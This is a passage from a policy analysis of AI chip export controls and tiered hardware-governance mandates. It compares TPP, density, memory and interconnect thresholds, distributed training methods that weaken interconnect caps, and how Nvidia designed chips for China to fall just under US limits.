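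Burga's proposal reduces the risk of trusting a weak feature. It tightens the rule for ordinary chips and leaves the rule for certified chips unchanged, so if a certified mechanism failed, enforcement would be no worse than before. Makers would have to prove that their mechanisms work, and the government could revoke a certificate if someone found a way around them. Burga cites a 2016 precedent in which BIS exempted some data transfers from export restrictions if the sender encrypted the data to a high standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

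Burga also argues that the features should be optional at first, because requiring them on every exported chip could force makers to install mechanisms that aren't commercially viable yet. Burga makes an exception for timed location checks, which current chips can support. The risk of requiring a mechanism too early is a good argument for making an interconnect restriction an optional way to qualify for a lower tier until makers have shown that it works.

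None of this seems to have led to an exemption. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS announced that it would rescind the January 2025 rule, including the licence exception that Burga wanted to amend. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its review of some chip exports to China, but it used different criteria: a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, so neither number measures how well the chip works in a cluster.

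The idea returned in a draft rule that Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described on 5 March 2026. The draft would have required a licence even for small installations, but offered an exemption to those with fewer than 1,000 chips. The exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to agree to use software that prevented the chips from joining others in a cluster. Buyers who wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from US officials. The administration was considering making larger orders conditional on security guarantees or investment in US data centers.

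This resembles the second use, in that accepting a restriction earns a lighter procedure. However, the draft set its tiers by the size of the installation, not the speed of each chip. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the limit was reportedly 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or equivalent computing capacity, which would allow considerably more than 1,000 of the older H100s.

The draft also relied on software that the buyer agreed to use, which a dishonest buyer could remove. Attestation might reveal the removal if it covered that software, but firmware measurements alone would not. It is also unclear from the press description whether the exempt chips could connect to one another. If they couldn't, a buyer with 500 chips couldn't run any model too large for a single chip. A drafter should state how many chips may work together and at what speed.

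The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for review. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the government's notice gave no reason. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration, and people familiar with the draft said it seemed quite burdensome. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an administration official called the discussions preliminary. The draft shows that officials considered an anti-clustering condition, but not that they found one that works. The main changes in BIS's November 2026 rule don't include such a condition.

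### What a restricted set can still do

A fixed set of chips still gives its owner a lot of computing power. A set of 256 H100s would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations by itself, so it is poorly suited to training a frontier model. In two months, though, it could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on more than a trillion tokens. The same number of faster chips would do this sooner, so a rule should limit a set's total TPP rather than its number of chips.

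The restriction has even less effect on inference (running a finished model). A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 GB, which just fits in an H100's 80 GB of memory, so one chip can run it without communicating with any other. Larger models need several chips, but these can all be inside the set.

The answers take up very little bandwidth. If the set generates 1 million tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 megabytes (MB) per second, or 0.4% of the permitted 1 GB. A government that fears surveillance or automated cyberattacks with existing models would gain almost nothing from the restriction. Offline licensing is better against these uses because it can switch off the whole chip, and Burga's draft text lists it as a way to reduce misuse through large-scale inference.

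Some kinds of training also resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the developer updates the model to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and separate groups of chips can do this with little communication. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using attempts generated by contributors' machines in different places, connected over the internet.

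### Training methods that communicate less

Methods that let distant groups of chips train one model together challenge interconnect restrictions more directly. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group train its own copy for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests with eight groups and fairly small models, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

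Under a 1 GB per second limit, each step of ordinary training for the 70-billion-parameter model took 4 seconds of work and at least 140 seconds of waiting. If the groups exchange data once every 500 steps, the same wait comes after about 33 minutes of work, so the chips are idle about 6.5% of the time. With many groups the exchange could take twice as long, but the chips would still work nearly 90% of the time.

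Later results suggest that the method isn't limited to small models. In 2025, Google researchers tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that its disadvantage compared with ordinary training shrank as models grew. In March 2026, the Covenant-72B team reported using a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants connected over the internet. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

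These runs are still far from the frontier. Matching a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 39 sets of 256, and low-communication methods tend to lose quality as the number of groups rises. A developer would also have to handle failures and delays across many sites. An interconnect restriction can therefore make a large training run slower, more expensive and less certain to succeed, but it can't be relied on to prevent one. It will probably become less effective as the methods improve. Belfield (2024) acknowledged in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for governing AI through large concentrations of chips.

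A regulator could respond by lowering the cap, but not by much. It would have to cut the cap from 1 GB to 2 MB per second to offset a 500-fold reduction in communication. The set generating 1 million tokens per second needs 4 MB per second, so the new cap would slow the ordinary customers whom the lighter tier is supposed to help.

A developer could join 40 restricted sets with a low-communication method without breaking a key or altering any firmware, and attestation would still show 40 compliant sets. This matters more when the restriction qualifies chips for a lower tier than when it is a duty of the top tier. In the top tier, location checks and metering could still reveal the project, but in the lightest tier officials would have only an inventory.

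A restricted chip should therefore move down only one tier. In the illustrative three-tier schedule, a top-tier chip in a fixed set could be exempt from metering but keep its location checks, which are cheap and don't depend on how the chips communicate. The exemption should expire unless the regulator renews it after testing the restriction against current training methods. Its limit should apply to the combined total of all sets one buyer controls, because a limit on each set does little if a company can buy unlimited sets.

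## Drawing the boundaries between tiers

Before a rule can let a restricted chip drop one tier, its drafter has to define where each tier starts by choosing which chip property to measure and what threshold to set. US export law is the best example, because officials and legislators have already drawn several boundaries that divide the same products differently.

### The two bands of 3A090

Under the current text of class 3A090, which the Federal Register printed in February 2025, a chip can fall into each band in two ways. The criteria use total processing performance (TPP), which is speed times bit length, and performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of die.

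| Band | A chip is in the band if it has | Or if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a date in the entry when it amended it in April.

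The upper band seems to have been built around the A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip of 2020. The A100 has a TPP of about 4,990 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.0. The thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92 are just under those values, so band a roughly covers chips at least as powerful as the A100 and smaller chips with about the same performance density or higher.

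Exporters can use two licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for data-center chips in band b but not for those in band a. Under NAC, which covers Macau and the embargoed countries, the exporter must notify the bureau 25 days before shipping and can go ahead unless officials object. ACA covers the other controlled destinations and requires no advance notice.

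The October 2023 rule in the Federal Register replaced four earlier sub-paragraphs with these two bands. Its density test is aimed at buyers who wire together small chips. The test puts a quarter-size H100 in band a, even though the chip's TPP is below 4,800. But it doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a tenth-size H100, with a TPP of about 1,580, falls outside both bands at any density.

The table's second test for band b also has a small drafting fault. It sets no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 meets the definitions of both bands. A tiered mandate should place a chip that meets two definitions in the higher tier.

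### The 2026 lines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a much higher threshold. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence to send a band-a chip to China. Since January they have judged applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the chip's working memory, and the total includes memory both inside the package and beside it. The easier review applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau.

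The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so a clock speed half a percent higher would have disqualified it. A threshold this close to a product's performance works well for admitting that product, but it is little guide to the performance at which chips become dangerous.

The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, sets two performance thresholds for chips. *AI OVERWATCH Act* (Banks, Warren and colleagues, 2026) set out the Senate version in April, and Brian Mast's June amendment to the House defence bill uses the same thresholds. Sending a "covered" chip to a company in, or controlled from, a country of concern would require a licence. Officials would have to refuse the licence if the chip were "restricted".

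| Test (meeting any one is enough) | Covered | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 21,000 |
| TPP with density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB per second | None |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 GB per second | None |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth together | 1,700 GB per second | None |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026 | No separate test | Any of the TPP or TPP-with-density values in the "covered" column |

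Anything in class 3A090 or 4A090 also counts as covered, whatever its numbers, unless it meets one of the bill's exclusions.

Under the last row, a small data-center card with a TPP of 1,700 and a density of 4 would be restricted if it went on sale in 2027, while the H200, with nine times the TPP, would remain only covered because it is older. The date is presumably there to stop makers from designing new products for the Chinese market, but it doesn't measure what a chip can do.

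The negotiators may have changed some of these figures. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the act as blocking sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China for at least 18 months. That doesn't match the June text, which barred the Commerce Department from modifying the thresholds until 24 months after it and other agencies had sent Congress an AI strategy.

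### Eight chips, four measures

The following table applies these boundaries to eight products. The speeds and bandwidths are rounded from the makers' published specifications, and some of the densities rely on outside estimates of die area. The last column uses the June text.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Export class today | AI Overwatch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 22 | 8,000 | Band a | Restricted |
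| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 9 | 6,000 | Band a | Covered, on the likelier reading |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 4,800 | Band a | Covered |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Band a | Covered |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, Workstation Edition | 8,000 | 11 | 1,790 | Band a, but can use NAC or ACA | Exempt |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (gaming) | 3,600 | 9.5 | 960 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Neither band | Covered |
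| Nvidia L4 (small data-center card) | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 | Band a | Covered |

None of the eight chips is in band b. That band includes the A30, a slower relative of the A100 with a TPP of about 2,640 and a density of 3.2.

The chips' ranking depends heavily on the measure. The MI325X is second by TPP but sixth by density, behind a gaming card. The H20 is seventh by TPP and last by density, but fourth by memory bandwidth, ahead of the H100. Only the B200 keeps the same rank on every measure.

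**TPP** measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, so it is a good guide to how much the chip adds to a training run. Its main weakness is that it leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

Anyone can calculate TPP from a data sheet, but it is hard to confirm in a laboratory that a chip's TPP is no higher than stated. The January rule requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the TPP, bandwidths and memory capacity are at or below the stated figures. However, a benchmark shows only that a chip reaches at least a certain speed. A low result may be due to poor software, or to circuits that the maker has switched off and someone could switch on again.

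**Performance density** measures how tightly a chip packs its arithmetic, which indicates how well a group of small chips could replace a large one. It puts the L4 in the strictest export class while the H20 is in none, even though the L4 is a low-power card with less than a tenth of the H20's memory bandwidth.

Density also depends on die area, which makers often don't publish. A laboratory can open the package and measure the silicon, but the density still depends on which dies count. The MI325X has eight dies that do arithmetic, with a total area of about 920 square millimetres, stacked on four base dies that hold cache and connections and total about 1,480 square millimetres. The regulation counts all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which appears to include the base dies and gives a density of about 9. If a regulator decided that the base dies weren't "logic", the density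 would rise to about 23, which is above the AI Overwatch Act's limit of 21 and would put the MI325X in the same tier as the B200. A drafter who uses density should say whether base dies count.

**Memory bandwidth** tracks how fast a chip can run a finished model. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a 70 GB model, the H20 can do this at most 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 times per second, and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 is much faster.

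The published thresholds didn't cover Nvidia's H20, so the bureau had to restrict it by name. Compute Law Blog recounts that in April 2025 the bureau sent letters to Nvidia and AMD that effectively stopped exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, then approved licences for them in August.

Memory bandwidth is probably the easiest of these figures to verify, because an inspector can count the memory chips, look up their speed and run a simple test. But tiers based on bandwidth would misplace chips that have high arithmetic performance and modest memory bandwidth. For example, the RTX PRO 6000 has more than three times the H20's TPP but less than half its memory bandwidth.

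**Interconnect bandwidth** indicates how well a chip works in a cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as the total rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. An H100 has about 900 GB per second over its links to other GPUs and 128 GB per second over its connection to the rest of the server. The total of about 1,028 is just under the AI Overwatch Act's threshold of 1,100, so the Act would cover the H100 only because of its other specifications.

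This measure misplaces only chips that aren't AI processors. A large network switch chip, for example, can move more than 6,000 GB per second in each direction but does no AI training. Huizenga's amendment for the Chip Security Act excludes network switch chips by name. The June text of the AI Overwatch Act excludes central processors but doesn't mention switches, so its coverage of switches may depend on whether they contain a "digital processing unit".

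### When the exporter didn't design the chip

These measures depend on having reliable figures from the chip's designer. A factory that makes a chip for another company may have neither a reliable data sheet nor any way to learn how the customer will sell the chip. When a factory or packaging company is the exporter, the rule in the Federal Register therefore presumes the worst case, which is that an advanced logic chip is in band a and meant for data centers.

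A factory can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that the bureau has approved or that temporarily counts as authorized. Otherwise, it can use the transistor count, which it calculates by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. The presumption no longer applies if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors and either the factory packages the chip outside the embargoed countries or an approved company does the packaging. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches the 30 billion limit.

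Transistor count is a crude measure, because a transistor may store data or handle a display instead of doing matrix arithmetic. But the factory can calculate it without trusting its customer, so it is a useful fallback for a mandate too. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, apparently by mistake, so the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year.

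### Designed or marketed for data centers

All of these rules also depend on what a product is for. In the current regulation, a chip not designed or marketed for data centers is outside both bands if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, it is in band a but is eligible for NAC or ACA.

Without this test, the RTX 5080 would be in the strictest class. Its TPP is only 3,600, but its density of 9.5 is far above the 5.92 threshold. Most fast gaming cards would be in that class too. Density can't separate a gaming card from a small data-center card, because both contain the same kind of tightly packed silicon.

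The test is weak because it depends on the seller's description. A company that fills a warehouse with 500 gaming cards has built a small data center, but the law still treats them as gaming cards. Products with the same chip can also be labelled differently. Nvidia uses its GB202 chip in a gaming card, the RTX 5090, and in the Workstation and Server Editions of the RTX PRO 6000. Under the current regulation, the Workstation Edition can use the licence exceptions, but the Server Edition can't.

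The pending bills would give the seller's description more weight. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act both exclude products that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, however high their TPP. The Workstation Edition would be exempt from both, despite a TPP of 8,000, and so would a future gaming card as fast as an H100. One clause in Huizenga's amendment is narrower and refers to "artificial intelligence datacenter use", so a maker might argue that it doesn't cover a server card sold for rendering films.

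The simplest fix is to keep the current regulation's ceiling. Below a TPP of 4,800, a drafter could let the maker's description of a chip determine whether it must carry its tier's features, since the stakes are lower and the alternative is to regulate millions of gamers. Above 4,800, the chip would carry those features however the maker describes it. The drafter could also define "designed for data centers" by things an inspector can see, such as cooling that only works in a server rack or connectors that join cards into a larger system.

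The marketing test has another weakness for hardware features, because it doesn't spare the maker the design work when a gaming card and a server card use the same silicon. The maker has to put the key store into both. The test can still be a sensible way to decide which products must have the feature switched on.

### "And" or "or"

When a drafter defines a tier by more than one measure, the choice between "and" and "or" can matter more than the thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are a TPP of 4,800 and a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second. The H20, with a TPP of 2,370 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, is outside the tier if a chip has to meet both thresholds, but inside it if either is enough. The other seven chips in the table are classified the same way under both versions.

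If a tier covers only chips that exceed every threshold, a designer can take a chip out of it by lowering one figure. The first version of 3A090, in 2022, required both fast arithmetic and fast links, so it didn't cover the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic but slower links. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, lowering one figure doesn't remove a chip that exceeds several, but the tier also includes chips that a single threshold catches by mistake, such as switch chips, which have fast links.

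The effects of "and" and "or" reverse when the drafter describes the lighter tier instead of the heavier one. The January rule gives a chip the easier review if its TPP is under 21,000 *and* its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB per second, so a chip faces the presumption of denial if *either* figure reaches its limit. An H200 with its memory bandwidth raised to 7,000 GB per second would lose the easier review. If the bureau had written "or", the chip would have kept it, because its TPP is only 15,800. To avoid confusing the two, a mandate should define every tier by the thresholds a chip must reach to enter it.

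Some pairs of tests do need to be joined by "and", because even a small chip can have a high density. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 100 square millimetres has a density of nearly 3. That passes the 1.6 test for band b, but the regulation excludes the processor because it also requires a TPP of at least 2,400. The AI Overwatch Act sensibly combines the two approaches by pairing density with a minimum TPP, then treating each pair, and each bandwidth test, as sufficient by itself.

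### Boundaries for a governance mandate

Officials chose the 21,000 export line to decide which chips the United States might sell to China, not which chips need a usage meter. Reusing the export lines would be convenient because exporters already know how to apply them. But if the top tier started at 21,000, the H100, H200 and MI325X would not be metered, even though 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month.

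A better approach is to match each measure to the feature it triggers. Metering is about the number of operations, so its boundary should use TPP. A smuggled chip is valuable for running models as well as for training them, so the boundary for location checks should use TPP or memory bandwidth, whichever brings the chip in. For the illustrative three-tier schedule, with no marketing exemption, that might give:

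| Tier | Main feature added | Starts at | Chips from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and attestation | TPP of 1,600 | L4, RTX 5080 |
| 2 | Location verification | TPP of 4,800, or memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second | H20, RTX PRO 6000 |
| 3 | Usage metering | TPP of 12,000 | H100, H200, MI325X, B200 |

The tiers deliberately leave out performance density. The export rules use it to catch small chips that would otherwise escape control altogether, but here the first tier already covers any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Leaving density out also avoids the argument about base dies. However, a quarter-size H100 would get only the first tier's features, so a drafter who worries about large clusters of such chips might want to add density back to the second tier.

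The 12,000 line is about midway between the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100, so a rounding error or a slightly faster clock wouldn't change either card's tier. But eight chips are too few to base a threshold on. Amazon's Trainium2, at roughly 10,700, is closer to the line than either card, and a drafter should plot every data-center chip on sale before fixing a number. Any fixed number also becomes outdated as chips improve. The A100, which seems to have been the basis for the export threshold, now has a lower TPP than Nvidia's best gaming card.

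## How designers build to a boundary, and what a drafter can do about it

The 12,000 line falls in a gap between today's products, but makers will plan their next chips knowing where it is. Under the illustrative schedule, a chip with a TPP of 12,100 would need a usage meter and one with a TPP of 11,990 would not, although buyers would barely notice the difference in speed. Economists call this kind of sudden rise in the maker's costs a notch, and it gives the maker a reason to design a chip that falls just below the boundary.

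### When it pays to cut a chip back

Let *c* be what crossing the boundary costs the maker per chip. It includes the features, any delay in reaching the market, and the profit lost from buyers who refuse a chip that has those features. The maker compares *c* with what it would lose by selling a slower chip:

loss per chip = TPP given up × profit per unit of TPP + cost of producing the slower version

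If the loss is less than *c*, the maker gains by cutting the chip back.

Suppose that, for each chip, profit rises by $1.50 with each unit of TPP, the features and delay cost $600, and a slower version costs $100 to test and support. Cutting a chip planned at 12,200 TPP to just below 12,000 would cost the maker about 200 × $1.50 + $100 = $400, which is less than $600, so the maker cuts it. Cutting a chip planned at 12,500 would cost $850, so the maker adds the features instead. The break-even point is about 12,333. Cutting the H100, at 15,800, would cost $5,800, so its maker would keep its performance unchanged.

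The $100 figure applies only if the maker starts with an existing chip and switches parts of it off. A new design costs far more. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip on a 5-nanometre process at more than $500 million. Spread over a million chips, that is $500 each, which uses up most of the $600 saving even before counting any loss of speed. Chips built to a boundary are therefore likely to be cut-down versions of faster ones.

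Lost sales can cost a maker more than engineering. If one buyer in ten refuses a metered chip and each sale earns $15,000, the maker loses another $1,500 on average for each chip it would have sold. That raises *c* to about $2,000 and makes it worthwhile to cut back chips as far as nearly 1,300 TPP above the line. Some buyers are wary. CSIS recounts that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. A maker can also sell two versions, a metered one and a slower one for customers who object, so the notch may shift only part of its sales below the line.

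### One large notch or two small ones

A drafter might hope to weaken the incentive by splitting the $600 duty into two $300 duties at different boundaries. With the same assumptions:

| | One $600 notch | Two $300 notches |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 12,000 | 4,800 and 12,000 |
| Planned TPP of the chips worth cutting back | 12,000–12,333 | 4,800–4,933 and 12,000–12,133 |
| Combined width of the ranges | 333 | 267 |
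| Average TPP given up | 167 | 67 |

If planned chips are spread evenly over the scale, the two small notches move a fifth fewer of them than the large one does, and each moved chip loses less speed, but chips are now slowed in two parts of the market. Fewer move because a slower version costs the maker $100 either way, which is a bigger share of the $300 saved at a small notch. If the slower version cost $300, the small notches would move no chips, while the large one would still move those planned up to 200 TPP above the line.

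Smaller notches reliably reduce how far designers cut, but they may not reduce how many chips get cut. A maker normally adds speed until the next unit costs about as much as it earns, so the last few units may bring in almost no profit. In the simplest model, where producing a slower version costs nothing, the range grows with the square root of *c*. Halving the notch then shortens the range by only 29%, and two half-size notches move about 1.4 times as many chips as one large one.

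### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia has been building to US export thresholds since 2022. The table gives the limit that mattered most for each chip. The figures for the gaming cards follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Cut down from | Limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 600 GB/s over all connections | 464 |
| H800 | H100 | 600 GB/s over all connections | 528 |
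| H20 | H100's die | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 | RTX 4090's die | Density of 3.2 | 3.13 |
| L2 | L4's die | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,710 |
| RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,750 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5090D | 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 1,344 |
| RTX 6000D | RTX PRO 6000 | 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 1,398 |

**A800 and H800.** The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections totalling at least 600 GB per second. Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again* reports that Nvidia soon introduced the A800, then the H800 in March 2023. Nvidia cut the bandwidth between GPUs from 600 to 400 GB per second on the A800, and from 900 to 400 on the H800. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, notes that the chips kept their peak processing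 performance. However, the H800 lost most of its 64-bit speed, which scientific simulations need but AI training doesn't.

Chinese companies still wanted these chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that China's largest internet firms had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, or about $10,000 each. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links were an inconvenience its engineers could work around.

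In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its controls, explaining in the Federal Register that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. It removed interconnect speed, the measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, according to CSET. That change alone captured the A800 and H800, because both have a TPP above 4,800 and a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, although officials said the new density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

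Nvidia's next three data-center chips, the H20, L20 and L2, each came in just below a different threshold. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists their figures. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, where one test for the lower export band begins. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, so its density had to stay below 3.2, and it is 2% under that limit. The L2's density of 5.2 would have put it in the lower band if its TPP had reached 1,600.

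The H20 is about 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic. It has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB per second, as Guru3D reported, and more memory and memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of the three new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. That estimate is consistent with the H20's 19% higher memory bandwidth, but only when the chip serves few users at once.

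The older A30 shows how poorly a TPP threshold tracks this kind of work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* notes that the A30 was faster than the H20 at 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 2023 rule controlled the A30 but not the H20, although the H20 has more than four times the memory bandwidth.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers against redesigning a chip around a cut-off, saying "I'm going to control it the very next day." The bureau took 16 months to restrict Nvidia's H20. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the restriction, then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supply commitments. The government later approved licences, but Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, after the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from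 buying the chip. Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures for the L20 or L2.

CSIS cites an estimate that over 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China since 2022. CSIS says they went through gray markets, but Nvidia could sell the A800, H800 and H20 openly in China until regulators restricted each of them.

The October 2023 rule also caught the RTX 4090 gaming card, whose TPP of about 5,280 is above the 4,800 threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* describes the card as only just over the line. To make the RTX 4090D, Nvidia switched off 11% of the card's processing cores but kept all 24 GB of memory. It sold the 4090D at the RTX 4090's original Chinese list price of 12,999 yuan and said the new card was about 5% slower in demanding games. An owner can bring the 4090D back above 4,800 by raising the clock speed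 by 2%, but its legal TPP doesn't change because that figure comes from the published specification.

No later rule seems to have targeted the 4090D. Its successor, the RTX 5090D of January 2025, kept every core and lost only AI arithmetic speed, so gamers gave up very little. The bureau's April 2025 letters restricting the H20 reportedly set a memory-bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB per second. In August, Nvidia released a second version of the 5090D with memory and bandwidth each cut by a quarter.

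Reuters reported that Nvidia's RTX 6000D, a later data-center chip, had 1,398 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 2 GB per second below the limit. It sold poorly, and China's internet regulator then reportedly told large companies to stop buying it. Nvidia also planned the B30A, with one of the two processor dies in its B300, but in November 2025 the US government declined to allow it.

A product can fall just under a limit even if its designer didn't aim for it. AMD had released the MI325X more than a year before officials set the January 2026 review limit just above it.

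*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more positive about thresholds than this history might suggest. It concludes that the October 2023 update appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. This is a fair description of chips for training large models, but it fits chips for running them less well, since the H20 was legal and excellent at running them.

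### Why a feature requirement is a smaller notch

Chipmakers created all these designs to avoid losing a market. The H100 and H20 differ by about 13,400 TPP, which would be worth about $20,000 per chip at the illustrative $1.50 per unit of TPP. No maker would give up that much performance to avoid a $600 meter. Nvidia gave it up because it would otherwise have sold nothing in China.

Even the RTX 4090 may not be an exception. Nvidia could formally have kept exporting it to China after giving the bureau 25 days' notice, but if officials had objected, Nvidia would have lost its Chinese sales of the card. The export record therefore shows how precisely designers can hit a threshold, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so to avoid adding a governance feature.

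### What happened to Japanese cars

Japan's fuel-economy rules provide evidence from a milder notch. They set targets by weight class, and a car that enters a heavier class gets an easier target, so adding a few kilograms can substitute for improving the engine. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) looked for signs of added weight in government data on all new cars sold from 2001 to 2013. They counted model versions in 10 kg bins and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins at class boundaries. The curve estimates how many versions each bin would contain if the boundaries didn't matter. Any surplus at a boundary suggests that makers added weight to reach it.

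At 1,520 kg, where the target fell from 13 to 10.5 km per litre, Ito and Sallee found 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted. The extra versions had gained about 115 kg on average. Across the whole market, about 10% of versions had gained weight, by an average of 110 kg, though the share of cars sold could be higher or lower. When the government moved the boundaries in 2009, the clusters moved with them, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Ito and Sallee published a later version of the work in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2018.

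Even at the 830 kg notch, where the target fell by only 5%, there were about twice as many versions as expected. Carmakers can adjust weight finely, much as chipmakers can adjust speed by switching off units or lowering the clock. A modest feature requirement could therefore lead chipmakers to place some designs just below its boundary.

Not every regulatory threshold leads firms to shrink to stay under it. Ito and Sallee cite research in which livestock farms did shrink, but also a study of the US Clean Air Act that found that firms moved to unregulated counties and found no sign that they shrank.

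Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to other people, whereas a slightly slower chip is a problem only because it can do nearly the same work without a meter. A cluster of 10,000 chips with a TPP of 11,990 could perform 10^25 operations in about 38 days, compared with 29 days for 10,000 H100s.

### Using several measures

Each measure that US officials added to the export rules made the next chip Nvidia designed for China worse in some respect. Nvidia could make the H800 by slowing its chip-to-chip links, but it had to cut most of the H20's arithmetic performance, and after April 2025 it had to cut memory bandwidth too. A drafter can avoid a few rounds of redesign by covering every property that matters for the relevant use from the start.

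The drawback of a broader test is that it covers more products and is harder to apply. CSET notes that the 2023 criteria reached fast gaming chips and slower data-center chips as well as those needed to train frontier models. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other firms would break it unknowingly or restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

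Extra measures also don't help if the designer lies about them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that factories used to find it very hard to detect customers who misrepresented a chip's performance, and that chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached Huawei. The bureau's remedy, the worst-case presumption for factories, applies to all logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, so it also burdens makers of chips unrelated to AI.

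### Smaller steps and gradual duties

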